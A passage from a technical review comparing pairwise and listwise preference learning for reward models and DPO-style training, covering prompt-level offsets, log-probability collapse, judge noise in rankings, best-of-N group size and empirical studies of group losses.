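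In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, differencing made even the ranking within prompts worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ordered 68.1% of pairs correctly when trained with correct means and 65.0% without means. The answers selected with correct means were rated 0.060 points higher than those selected without them, and 0.180 points higher than those selected by a Bradley-Terry model. Lee and colleagues' trade-off may explain why the two datasets gave different results. About a quarter of the variance in HelpSteer's ratings lies between prompts, so differencing removes a substantial offset. In HelpSteer2 the share is close to zero, which leaves little to remove, and the groups contained just two responses, the size at which differencing loses the most information. But the datasets also differ in their raters and responses, and all versions used training settings chosen for pointwise regression,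 which may have disadvantaged the others.

A level that the loss leaves undetermined can still be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six public reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, and subtracted each prompt's average score on separately generated reference answers. This keeps the ranking within every prompt but removes most of the prompt's level. When answers from HelpSteer were selected across prompts, the subtraction lowered their average helpfulness for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The averages had been between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. If the levels were arbitrary, removing them should have improved the selection or left it unchanged.

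Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model trained on pairs, had the largest loss. Subtraction changed half of its selected answers. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced, so the average across all its selections fell by 0.33 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two commercial language models used as judges, also selected worse answers after the subtraction, by 0.10 and 0.22 points respectively.

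A likely reason is that a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns from pairs that each correct step is worth a point, it will also give high scores to a group of answers that all have many correct steps. Pairwise data therefore determine part of the level indirectly. In the linear two-feature example, they determine all of it except the part that comes from features that never vary within a prompt.

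The levels are still unreliable. On HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores lies between prompts, although almost none of the variance in the human ratings does. For five of the six models, a cut-off that keeps 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer keeps 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. Recalibrating the scores with the reference answers did not clearly improve them. The mean-rating target helped, but it requires numerical ratings, which preference datasets often lack. It is also uncertain how much a language model gains from better filtering, since a preliminary test that fine-tuned one on the filtered data found no difference.

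### When the score is the policy's own log-probability

In DPO and similar methods, the score of a response is based on the log-probability that the policy gives it, so the level of the scores has a concrete meaning. If the preferred and rejected responses both become a million times less likely, the difference between their log-probabilities stays the same, and so does the loss. But the policy now gives the lost probability to other text that nobody has judged.

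*ECHO* describes an extreme case of this, caused by a "common-mode offset", a vector added to the model's final hidden state. The hidden state is the list of numbers from which the output layer calculates a logit, or unnormalised log-probability, for every token in the vocabulary. The offset is different from b(x), which is a number added to the scores for one prompt. Li and colleagues measure the offset by running the model on the same rejected responses before and after training, subtracting the old hidden state from the new one at each token, and averaging the results. The vector is nearly the same for different prompts, and for preferred and rejected responses.

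The loss does depend on this vector, but only weakly. Call the vector u, let w_v be the output layer's weights for token v, and let p_v be that token's probability before the shift. Adding u changes the log-probability of the actual next token y by

w_y·u − log Σ_v p_v exp(w_v·u)

The first term varies with the token, so the shift does not cancel exactly. But suppose u raises the logit of one obscure token, whose probability was e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion), by 30 and leaves the others unchanged. The log-probability of every other token then falls by 10. If neither response contains the obscure token, both lose 10 per token and the margin between their average log-probabilities is unchanged, even though the policy now generates the obscure token almost every time.

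Li and colleagues prove that for small shifts, the loss changes only with the part of u along a single direction, which depends on how preferred and rejected responses differ. For four collapsed models, they added the learned vector to the original model's hidden states and recalculated the scores. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell by 15 to 65 per token, but the margin between them changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 in an average list.

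In their main experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, using a Plackett-Luce loss on each response's average log-probability per token. The trained model identified the best response in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists. But 89% of the probability that training removed from the original predictions went to one meaningless token, "textt". Of the model's samples, 96% were degenerate, and nearly all of those repeated "textt". They trained 17 base models this way, and 14 collapsed within six times the usual training length.

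Interventions support the claim that the vector caused the collapse. Adding the vector to an untrained copy of the model produced the same repetition on every test prompt, while random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the vector's effect on the collapsed model's logits reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

The collapse doesn't depend on using lists, because a pairwise version of the loss also produced it. The size of the margin at which the loss's gradient becomes negligible matters more. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after the usual amount of training on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers. SimPO is a pairwise loss that also uses the average log-probability per token, but adds a target margin. The last column gives the share of prompts on which an outside reward model scored the trained model's sample higher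 than the original model's.

| Loss | Margin per token at which the gradient fades | Lost probability that went to one token | Degenerate samples | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, β = 0.12 | 42 | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| The same with a reference model | 42 | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 7% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.3 | 4% | 3% | 68% |

A reference model does not prevent the collapse, because it too enters the loss only through a difference. DPO avoids the collapse because it sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so a modest total margin, spread over an average of 182 tokens, requires only a small change per token. SimPO's samples rarely repeated themselves but drifted into strings of unrelated words. When Li and colleagues updated all of the model's weights and trained for three times as long, SimPO collapsed too.

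The collapse is therefore a risk with losses that demand large margins. It should not be expected from ordinary DPO, which did not collapse even after three times the usual training. SimPO also did better when it started, more realistically, from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. With its recommended settings, its samples beat the starting model's on 63% of prompts. After three times as much training, that share fell to 34%, although accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 67% to 75%. Across 17 training runs on UltraFeedback, higher ranking accuracy went with worse samples, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Checking only whether a policy ranks held-out responses correctly can therefore miss a decline in the quality of its samples.

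Li and colleagues' own remedy is to subtract the current common-mode offset from the hidden states of rejected responses before computing the loss, so that a growing offset no longer lowers those responses' scores. They also penalise the offset's length, its largest effects on individual logits, or both. On the driving data, they keep a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term that rewards the policy for making the preferred response likely in absolute terms. With this recipe, none of four base models collapsed at up to three times the usual training length, and pairwise accuracy remained between 94% and 96%. At six times the usual length, two further models needed an extra penalty on the part of the shift that varies between tokens, and the penalty worked fully for only one.

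Simpler remedies did less to stop probability from concentrating on one token. On Llama-2 at three times the usual length, that token received 71% of the lost probability with the NLL term alone, 78% with N-DPO and 81% with DPO-Positive. The last two methods tie log-probabilities to those of the reference model. A penalty on the overall size of the logits also left about 65% on one token. But with the NLL term alone, only 2% of samples were degenerate, compared with 6% to 12% under the full recipe, because the repetition had moved to positions after the end of the answer. On UltraFeedback, the outside reward model scored the full recipe's samples higher than the original model's on 65% of prompts, about the same as with the NLL term alone (64%) or ordinary DPO (66% to 68%).

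## Do longer lists make the judgements themselves noisier?

Longer lists probably do make people's judgements noisier, at least in the lower places of a ranking, but a ranking of four can still be better than pairs despite a good deal of extra noise. The earlier calculation that a ranking of four is worth 3.8 separate comparisons assumed that the judge is equally reliable with any number of items. The remaining advantage depends on how quickly reliability falls as lists get longer, and on whether the developer is short of judgements, judging time or responses.

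### Lower places in a ranking

Economists ran into this problem when they began asking consumers to rank products instead of only choosing one. Their standard model, rank-ordered logit, is the same as the Plackett-Luce model, according to the manual for the statistics program Stata. If the model is right, full rankings estimate the same weights as first choices alone, but more precisely.

In practice, the estimated weights often change as lower places in the ranking are added. Chapman and Staelin reported this in 1982 and described a trade-off in which each further place reduces the sampling variance, but the lower places look more random. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, analysed rankings of eight mobile-phone options and found that the weights shrank towards zero as they added lower places. Rewards can be estimated from choices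 only relative to the judge's noise, so noisier judgements at the lower places would shrink the weights in this way.

The Hausman specification test checks whether such a change is larger than chance would produce. For a single weight, let b_top be the estimate from first choices and b_all the estimate from full rankings. The test statistic is

H = (b_top − b_all)² / [Var(b_top) − Var(b_all)]

The denominator is a difference of variances because b_all is the most precise estimate possible if the model holds. Suppose 1,000 rankings of four nearly equal responses give a weight of 0.30 from first choices and 0.22 from full rankings. With a feature variance of 1 within groups, the standard errors are 0.037 and 0.023, so H is 7.9. If all places were equally reliable, H would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time, so the developer should reject that assumption.

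There are two common remedies. Hausman and Ruud let each stage of the ranking have its own noise scale, so that the chance of choosing an item at stage k is proportional to exp(λ_k r), with λ₁ = 1 and smaller values where choices are noisier. Chapman and Staelin kept only the first few places, and decided where to stop by testing whether the weights were equal across places. Dropping the lower places loses some precision if they were reliable, but it doesn't bias the weights when the model holds.

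Weights can also shrink when every place in the ranking is equally reliable but the noise has a different shape from the one that Plackett-Luce assumes. Shrinking weights therefore do not prove that judges were careless. Yan and Yoo (2014) show this in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, using an example in which three options have true values of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each judge adds uniform noise to each value once, with the same variance as Plackett-Luce noise, and sorts the totals. With unlimited data, first choices give estimates of 2.21 and 1.27 for the first two options, while full rankings give 1.85 and 0.88. Normally distributed noise also produces lower estimates from full rankings.

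First choices imply that option 2 beats option 3 in 78% of direct comparisons, but among rankings with option 1 in first place, option 2 comes ahead of option 3 only 69% of the time. Option 1's win makes it more likely that option 2 had an unlucky draw, and under uniform noise this lowers option 2's chances by more than Plackett-Luce allows. A developer who fits that model will wrongly attribute the discrepancy to the judge getting tired.

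A more direct test is to put the same two responses, A and B, in lists of different lengths. If judges add noise to each response in the same way regardless of the rest of the list, then sort by the totals, A ranks above B equally often in every list, whatever the shape of the noise. In Yan and Yoo's uniform example, option 2 ranks above option 3 in 72% of all rankings, the same as in a direct comparison. If A ranked above B less often as lists grew, that would be evidence of extra noise.

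The advice to rank no more than about seven items usually goes back to George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven". Miller reviewed experiments in which people could reliably identify only about seven levels of a single quality, such as pitch, and repeat back only about seven items from memory. Neither task is much like ranking answers that stay on the screen. Hausman and Ruud found no general rule for how many places in a ranking to use, because it depended on the products and how many there were.

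A better reason for short lists is that the work of sorting grows faster than the list. A judge who sorts by comparing two items at a time may need five comparisons for a list of four (1.25 per item) and 16 for a list of eight (two per item).

### People using pairs and lists

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026, written in 2022) tested six ways of collecting judgements in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They analysed data from 360 online participants, half of whom judged summaries of news articles and half colour adjustments to photographs. Each participant used one interface: a single slider, a choice between two items with ties allowed, a slider for each of several items, a strict ranking, a ranking with ties, or a hybrid that involved placing items on a labelled scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent". After each answer, an optimiser proposed new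 summaries or photographs. Participants could stop after the first four rounds if they were satisfied, and the task ended after 20.

Participants took longer over lists than pairs. The fitted coefficients imply that a decision in the hybrid interface took 1.7 times as long as one in the pair interface for summaries, and 3.1 times as long for photographs. Comparing time per decision with time per item suggests that the lists held four items. The paper concludes that pairs and lists took about the same time per item, but its coefficients support this only for summaries. For photographs, participants spent about 1.6 times as long on each item in a list as on each item in a pair.

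The study can't show which interface gave the more accurate judgements, because taste in summaries and colours has no correct answer. Ou and colleagues relied on proxies, such as word overlap with a human-written summary and the utility that the optimiser inferred from people's answers. Pairs and the hybrid list did not differ significantly on word overlap. Ou and colleagues write in their discussion that the hybrid had higher inferred utility in both tasks, but in their reported coefficients it was 0.17 higher than pairs for photographs and 0.23 lower for summaries. People also didn't reliably finish in fewer rounds with lists.

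Forcing a strict order did seem to make judging harder. For summaries, participants who could not record ties ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could. For photographs, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. A judge who sees no difference between two responses but must rank them adds a random result to the data, and longer lists contain more near-ties.

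Ou and colleagues recommend lists, preferably with a scale that shows how far apart the items are, when a developer can ask only a few questions. They recommend pairs when quick decisions matter most. They advise against rating single items in a sequence of judgements, because people's standards drift.

An earlier experiment also favours comparisons over separate ratings, but it doesn't compare pairs with joint rankings. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016), 600 crowd workers judged ten paintings by star ratings, by numbers of their own choosing and by comparing all 45 pairs. The workers then saw the three rankings without knowing which method had produced each. Excluding ties, 243 preferred the ranking from pairs, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from free numbers. Comparing pairs took the most time in total, and it collected 45 answers from each worker instead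 of ten, which gave it more chances to average out mistakes.

### Repeating an AI judge's verdict

An AI judge can give different answers when a developer repeats the same question. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, measured this for gpt-oss-20b, a language model that judged the reasoning in answers to questions about images. They took 500 prompts with eight answers each and ran the judging four times. The judge either scored every answer separately or ranked together all the answers to a prompt that had passed an automatic correctness check, with ties allowed. Jia and colleagues converted each answer's rank into the share of the other ranked answers it placed above, counting a tie as half, and subtracted the group's mean.

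The average variance across repeats was 0.026 for separate scores and 0.016 for joint ranking, a reported reduction of 37.6%. Joint ranking also needs one call to the judge per prompt instead of eight. Jia and colleagues argue that the judge applies slightly different standards in separate calls but the same standard to all the answers in a single call.

The reward calculation may explain part of the reduction. Subtracting the group mean lowers the variance of eight independent scores by an eighth, which alone would reduce it from 0.026 to about 0.023. Answers that failed the correctness check also received a ranking reward of zero every time, so their ranking rewards had no variance. If the average of 0.016 includes these zeros and fewer than 62% of the answers passed, the variance among the answers the judge ranked was at least as high as under separate scoring.

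A judge can have low variance without being accurate. One that gave every answer 0.5 would have zero variance, and one that consistently preferred the longest answer could also do well on the stability test. The policy trained on joint rankings did reach higher accuracy than the one trained on separate scores, but the stability test didn't compare any ranking with a trusted one. Jia and colleagues also didn't include a pairwise judge or vary the length of the list. Their result therefore supports judging answers together instead of separately, but it doesn't show whether a judge should see two answers at a time or eight.

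### How much extra noise a list of four can bear

Suppose the judge's noise has s times the standard deviation in a list of four that it has in a pair. With nearly equal responses, the information in a ranking then falls by a factor of s². A ranking that was worth 3.83 comparisons is now worth 3.83/s². If it costs t times as much as one comparison, the two methods break even when

s = √(3.83/t)

The table applies this to four kinds of limit, using the times from Ou and colleagues' study. The last column converts the noise into the judge's accuracy on two responses whose rewards differ by 1. In a direct comparison, that accuracy is 73.1%.

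| What the developer is short of | Cost of a ranking of four, in comparisons | Break-even noise | Accuracy at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judgements | 1 | 1.96 times | 62.5% |
| Judging time, summaries | 1.7 | 1.52 times | 65.9% |
| Responses | 2 | 1.38 times | 67.3% |
| Judging time, photographs | 3.1 | 1.12 times | 71.0% |

When the number of judgements is limited, noise would have to nearly double to cancel the list's advantage. When judging time is limited and the items are photographs, a 12% increase in noise is enough, because people can compare two photographs quickly.

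These thresholds apply to nearly equal responses, and lists tolerate more noise when responses clearly differ in quality. In the running example, with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a ranking can have about twice the noise of two randomly chosen comparisons and still be as informative, compared with 1.38 times for nearly equal responses. Some extra noise removes less information than the formula suggests because A still comes ahead of D nearly every time.

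The extra noise may also affect only the lower places in the ranking. If the first choice stays as reliable as a direct comparison, the later choices can be 2.2 times as noisy before a ranking of four is no better than two comparisons. This assumes that the developer knows how noisy each place is and weights it accordingly. If the developer fits ordinary Plackett-Luce, which treats all places as equally reliable, the limit is 1.8 times.

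In the worst case, the judge picks the best response carefully and orders the other three at random. A developer who keeps only the first choice still gets as much information as 1.5 pairwise comparisons would give. Fitting the full ranking shrinks the estimated weight to 39% of its true value and leaves only as much information as 0.6 comparisons, less than a single pair would give. Discarding the lower ranks is therefore worthwhile when they are close to random, but it wastes information when they are reliable.

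A developer can test whether longer lists make a particular judge noisier by placing the same pairs of responses in lists of two and four, as described above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 73.1% to 67.3%, the threshold when responses are the limiting factor, the developer needs about 1,000 independent judgements at each list length.

### When labels are scarce and when responses are

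Many developers use larger groups without asking for a ranking. They generate K responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies how large K should be when the rejected response is either chosen at random from the others or the worst of them. The developer gets one labelled pair per group, so a larger K means generating more responses for each label.

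Increasing K has two opposing effects. One is a larger margin, the gap between two responses' rewards in the function that training aims at. For a simplified version in which the rejected response is a separate random draw, Pukdee and colleagues derive that function exactly:

r(x, y) = log[P_best(y|x)/P_base(y|x)] + c(x)

P_base is the probability of generating response y, P_best is the probability that y is the best of K responses, and c(x) is a shared offset. The margin between two responses is the difference in their log(P_best/P_base), because c(x) cancels. When there are many possible responses, this margin is close to (K − 1) log(F/F′), where F and F′ are the shares of possible responses that the first and second beat. Between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th, the margin is 0.59 for K = 2 and 4.1 for K = 8. With the larger margin, an estimate can be off by more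 before it ranks the two in the wrong order.

The comparisons also cover less of the range of quality, which Pukdee and colleagues call lower connectivity. The best of K responses is below the median only if all K are, which happens in a quarter of groups of two but only 0.4% of groups of eight. A reward model trained on groups of eight therefore gets little evidence about which of two below-median responses is better.

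Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a larger K when they have few labels and a smaller K when they have many. In a synthetic test of the simplified version, larger groups gave higher accuracy when there were few labelled pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, K = 2 did at least as well as larger groups, and at 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of K = 8.

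They then used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with an existing reward model as the judge. Larger K again helped most with few labels. With more data, smaller groups caught up but did not overtake them. Two settings reached the same accuracy:

| Responses per group | Labelled pairs | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 16,384 |

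The large groups needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many responses. Let g be the cost of generating a response, c₂ the cost of judging a pair and c₁₆ the cost of picking the best of 16. Groups of 16 are then cheaper when

c₁₆ < 4c₂ − 8g

Even if responses are free, picking the best of 16 must cost less than four pairwise judgements to be worthwhile. If a response costs half as much as a pairwise judgement, picking the best of 16 would have to cost nothing just to break even, so pairs are always cheaper. A knockout tournament finds the best of K in K − 1 comparisons, or 15 for K = 16. Pukdee and colleagues suggest about log₂ K comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Large groups therefore save labelling effort only when the judge can pick the best at a glance, as may be possible with images.

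The experiment also assumed a perfect judge, because the same reward model picked the best response and defined which response was best. A large group adds less information when the judge is noisy. If the responses are nearly equal and the judge follows Plackett-Luce, picking the best of 16 gives at most 1.9 times the information of one comparison, so it could not replace four comparisons as it did in this experiment.

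Before enlarging the groups, a developer can change which responses go into them. In Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, the margin between two responses grows when more of the generated responses fall between them in quality. They tested this with groups of four by making responses from certain quality ranges more or less common. On a safety dataset, where the important distinction is between harmful and acceptable answers, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. On grade-school mathematics, adding more of the highest-scoring responses also lowered accuracy, because the test required telling correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

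## Which does better in training when labels or rewards are noisy?

Training on several responses to each prompt usually works better than training on one random pair of them. But when both methods use the same groups of responses, a joint loss does not reliably beat a pairwise loss fitted to all the pairs. Much of the evidence is indirect, because only two of the studies below add noise of a known strength. In the others, the noise comes from the judge's mistakes. Some studies also change the kind of feedback, the loss and the amount of data together, so better results with lists can have more than one cause.

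### Added noise in groups of four

Wang trained small neural networks, with 8,000 to 260,000 parameters, to pick the best of four items. A fixed network gave each item a true reward, which three tests corrupted in the training data. The first used Gaussian noise with occasional outliers, the second used Cauchy noise, and the third reversed the winner in 5%, 10% or 20% of pairs. A fourth test had no label noise but changed the contexts between training and testing. Each test had three strengths and ten random seeds.

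The measure of success, WinMass, is the average probability the trained model gives to the truly best item. Guessing scores 0.25. Wang compared pairwise training with hard and soft labels, each with and without a reference model, and two listwise methods that both used the reference. The table shows the better of the two versions of each method, averaged over the three kinds of noise. The last row averages over the three strengths of the context change.

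| Condition | Pairs, no reference | Pairs with reference | Lists with reference | Lists' lead over pairs with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 0.671 | 0.769 | 0.797 | 0.028 |
| Medium noise | 0.560 | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.036 |
| Heavy noise | 0.497 | 0.720 | 0.737 | 0.017 |
| Changed contexts | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.019 |

Lists had the highest score in 11 of the 12 settings, as Wang says. The exception was the largest change of context, where pairs with soft labels scored 0.769 and lists 0.733. An earlier version of the paper claimed nine wins, but its printed figures appear to give seven, with pairwise hard labels slightly ahead in several of the noisier settings. Some leads in the later version are small, such as 0.005 with 5% of winners reversed and 0.009 under the heaviest Gaussian noise. They could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviation across seeds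 was below 0.05 for most entries, so the standard error of a ten-seed average could be up to 0.016.

The lead also doesn't grow steadily with the noise. Between light and heavy noise, lists lost 0.060 and pairs with a reference lost 0.049. The difference was larger with Gaussian noise and outliers, where lists lost 0.084 and pairs lost 0.052. This fits the earlier calculation, in which one misread reward distorts the target for a whole group. In the heaviest setting, each reward has a 20% chance of being an outlier, so 59% of groups of four contain at least one.

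Adding a reference model helped much more than switching from pairs to lists. Averaged over the nine noisy settings, adding the reference model to pairwise training raised WinMass by 0.168, and then moving from pairs to lists raised it by another 0.027. Wang's largest reported gain, 93%, is between two pairwise methods that scored 0.375 and 0.725. The paper describes this as DPO's performance degrading by 93%, but 0.375 is 48% below 0.725. The "standard DPO" in this comparison lacks DPO's usual reference model.

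Wang's reference model also had better data, because it trained for 30 steps on clean rewards before the noisy training began. With a random reference instead, the reported gain falls to between 8% and 15%. In a separate test of the listwise method with and without the reference, including it raised WinMass by 51% with outliers, 24% with Cauchy noise, 10% with reversed winners and 3.5% with changed contexts. Lists alone therefore provided little of the robustness. The schedule for updating the reference also mattered more than the choice between lists and pairs. With outliers, updating the reference every five epochs instead of keeping it fixed raised the score by 0.078, from 0.702 to 0.780, while lists led pairs by at most 0.056 in any setting.

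It is also unclear how much of the remaining lead comes from the joint loss, because the methods also differed in how much data they used. The listwise methods used all four items in every group, while the pairwise methods trained on a sample of the pairs.

WinMass also depends on how confident a model is, not only on whether it ranks the items correctly. In the running example, a model with the correct rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 gives A a probability of 0.644. Doubling all four rewards raises this to 0.865, although the order stays the same. A loss that produces wider gaps between rewards can therefore score higher on WinMass without ranking the items any better.

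The results for hard and soft labels are also difficult to interpret. Wang writes that hard labels won in seven of the 12 settings, but in the printed figures, soft labels are ahead in nine settings with a reference model and hard labels are ahead in ten without one. With the reference model, hard labels scored 0.714 and soft labels 0.722 under the heaviest Cauchy noise, where hard labels might seem safest.

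### Ranked lists of robot behaviour

LiRE, by Choi and colleagues, builds a ranked list of segments of robot behaviour from ordinary pairwise comparisons. The judge compares each new segment with one from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until the segment has a place. If the judge sees no difference between two segments, they share a rank.

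With 100 comparisons, this procedure ranks about 47 segments on roughly nine levels. The resulting list implies results for about 1,100 pairs. The usual alternative, comparing 100 unrelated pairs, covers 200 segments but gives only 100 results.

Choi and colleagues tested lists and separate pairs on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pulling a lever and closing a box. A program judged the comparisons using the true reward. Each method received 500 comparisons, which LiRE divided among five lists, and trained a reward model with a pairwise loss. On average across the tasks, policies trained with the list-based reward models succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, compared with 53.7% for separate pairs.

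Both of those figures use LiRE's own ratio formula for preference probabilities, but the benefit of lists does not depend on it. With the usual Bradley-Terry formula, lists averaged 45.9% and separate pairs 40.4%. Training the reward models for 5,000 passes over the data instead of 300 raised these averages to 74.6% and 56.7%.

Longer lists did better too. Choi and colleagues divided the same total of 500 comparisons into lists of different sizes:

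| Comparisons per list | Success, pressing a button | Success, pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate pairs) | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 50 | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 500 (one list) | 77.7% | 99.3% |

These comparisons change only the feedback, keeping the number of judgements and the loss the same, and they favour lists, but the judge made no mistakes. One wrong answer can cause more errors in a list than in a separate pair. Suppose a list has seven segments and a new segment is better than all of them. If the judge wrongly places it below the middle segment and answers correctly from then on, the new segment lands in fifth place. The list then wrongly ranks it below four segments, whereas a wrong answer about a separate pair affects only that pair.

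Choi and colleagues tested this risk by giving wrong answers with probabilities of up to 30%. Success still fell less with lists than with separate pairs. On the lever task, lists with 30% wrong answers did better than separate pairs with none. This is probably because the reward model compares a misplaced segment with dozens of others, many of them in roughly the right place. All the methods in this test used a pairwise loss, so the result supports collecting lists but doesn't show whether to fit them jointly.

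The advantage also depends on how fine the judgements are. LiRE did worse when the judge called more segments equal, and on the button task its lead disappeared once the smallest gap that counted as a difference was twice the usual size. In a small test with human feedback on one task, the success rate was 90.7% with lists and 43.3% with separate pairs. All the feedback came from one of the paper's authors, who made 200 comparisons for each method.

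In another experiment, Choi and colleagues changed only the loss, training reward models with a listwise loss on the lists that LiRE had built. The table compares the success rates with those of the pairwise loss. Its last two columns leave out one task, in which the arm must get past a wall to press a button.

| Comparisons | Listwise loss, all tasks | Pairwise loss, all tasks | Listwise, without the wall task | Pairwise, without the wall task |
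|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 67.0% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 82.9% | 76.7% | 83.1% |

The pairwise loss was ahead in 11 of the 16 combinations of task and budget. At 500 comparisons, its whole lead came from the wall task, where it reached 79% and the listwise loss reached 18%. A policy trained on the true reward reached only 56% on that task, so a higher success rate there doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate reward model. The listwise loss was far better at sweeping, reaching 99.5% compared with 77.5% for the pairwise loss. At 1,000 comparisons, the pairwise loss had a clearer lead.

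This listwise loss was ListNet, not the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the ranking. Choi and colleagues chose it because it was simpler than a loss over whole rankings, which they found took too much computation. ListNet needs a target score for each segment, so they gave the ranks evenly spaced scores. With four ranks and a maximum score R, the targets are R, 0.75R, 0.5R and 0.25R, even if the best two segments are almost identical and the third is much worse. The loss then fits each segment's chance of coming first, for ten segments at a time. A pairwise loss uses the order without assuming equal gaps, which may be why it did better.

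### Rankings from a vision-language model

Katkuri and colleagues tested Plackett-Luce against split pairs more directly, because their two methods differed only in how they fitted GPT-5.6 Luna's rankings. The robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each of 182 rounds, Luna ranked four groups of randomly chosen images. The table gives final success rates over five seeds, with 20 attempts per seed. Each cell shows the rate for Plackett-Luce first, then the rate for split pairs.

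| Feedback | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% | 45% / 54% |
| Rankings of 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% | 58% / 60% |
| Rankings of 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% | 54% / 48% |
| Separate pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |

The split fit was ahead in six of the nine matched comparisons and averaged 54% overall, against 52% for the joint fit. Only the joint fit's lead on the button task with rankings of five looked significant by itself (p = 0.045), and correcting for the nine comparisons raises p to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues cite this lead as tentative evidence for keeping the full ranking, but chance could easily have produced it.

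Five seeds are also too few to show that the two fits are equally good. For the door task with rankings of four, the reported p-value implies that only a gap of about 50 percentage points would have been significant. The joint fit's theoretical advantage at that length is far smaller, about 3% in standard error.

More surprisingly, longer rankings had no consistent advantage over separate pairs. All the methods in the table used four requests to GPT-5.6 Luna per round. Under the earlier assumptions, a ranking of five images has as much information as 5.4 separate comparisons, yet neither way of fitting the reward model to these rankings had a higher average success rate than separate pairs. Luna may have made more mistakes when ranking five images, or something other than the reward model's accuracy may have limited the policy. The paper doesn't report how often the rankings were correct,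 so we can't distinguish between these explanations.

Katkuri and colleagues tested the joint fit with three ranking sizes, so it had three chances to do well on each task, while each pairwise baseline had one. They stress that at least one size was competitive with the other methods on every task. But with so much variation between seeds, the best of three averages will often look good even when the methods are equally effective.

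Reducing the number of rankings seemed to matter more than changing the loss. With one ranking of three images per round instead of four such rankings, success on the drawer task fell from 74% to 49% for the joint fit and from 83% to 55% for the split fit. Results also varied more, with the split fit's five runs succeeding 0%, 95%, 100%, 0% and 80% of the time.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In preliminary tests with a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, as the judge, no policy learned to complete the test task, which was simply to reach a target.

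### Groups of language-model responses

*GroupDPO* studies how much a language model improves when training uses a group of responses instead of one pair. The main experiments used responses from 16 language models. A reward model scored the responses to each prompt, and the top eight served as positive examples and the bottom eight as negative ones (four of each for the largest model). The losses used only these two sets, without the scores or any ranking within a set.

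The paper tests four group losses:

- All-pairs, described earlier, averages the DPO loss over all positive-negative pairs.
- Margin applies the DPO loss once, to the difference between the average scores of the two sets.
- MPO raises the total softmax share of the positive responses.
- Softmax compares each positive response with a combined score for all the negative ones, in which the highest-scoring negatives count most.

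The paper also tests training on newly generated responses. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight responses to each mathematics problem, and an automatic check of the final answer marked each one correct or incorrect. The table gives average benchmark scores, with the main experiments in the first three columns and mathematics only in the last.

| Training | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion, new responses |
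|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 | 45.7 |
| Best and worst response | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 | Not reported |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 | 46.6 |
| Margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 | 47.3 |

Every group loss beat one random pair on three of the four models, but none did on Gemma. The ranking of the four group losses also changed between models, with all-pairs scoring highest on both Olmo models and lowest on Gemma and Qwen3. The gaps between group losses were mostly a point or less, and the results table has no error bars. The results therefore don't support preferring a more tightly coupled loss over an average of pairs.

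The gain from groups was also uneven across subjects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, moving from one random pair to all pairs raised the mathematics average from 52.8 to 59.6, but the average on reasoning, coding and instruction-following tasks rose only from 59.0 to 59.5. Models trained with the other three group losses scored lower on those tasks than the model trained on one random pair. The researchers chose between saved versions of each model partly by their mathematics scores, which may have favoured that subject.

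A single well-chosen pair can give much of the benefit of using all pairs. On the two Olmo models, pairing the best response with the worst achieved more than half of the improvement that all pairs gave over a random pair. This method used information that the group losses did not, because the scores determined which responses were best and worst. But the reported version used only one setting of β, while the group losses on the 7-billion-parameter model could use the best of four. At 32 billion parameters, all the methods used the same β, and the best-worst pair equalled Softmax and beat Margin.

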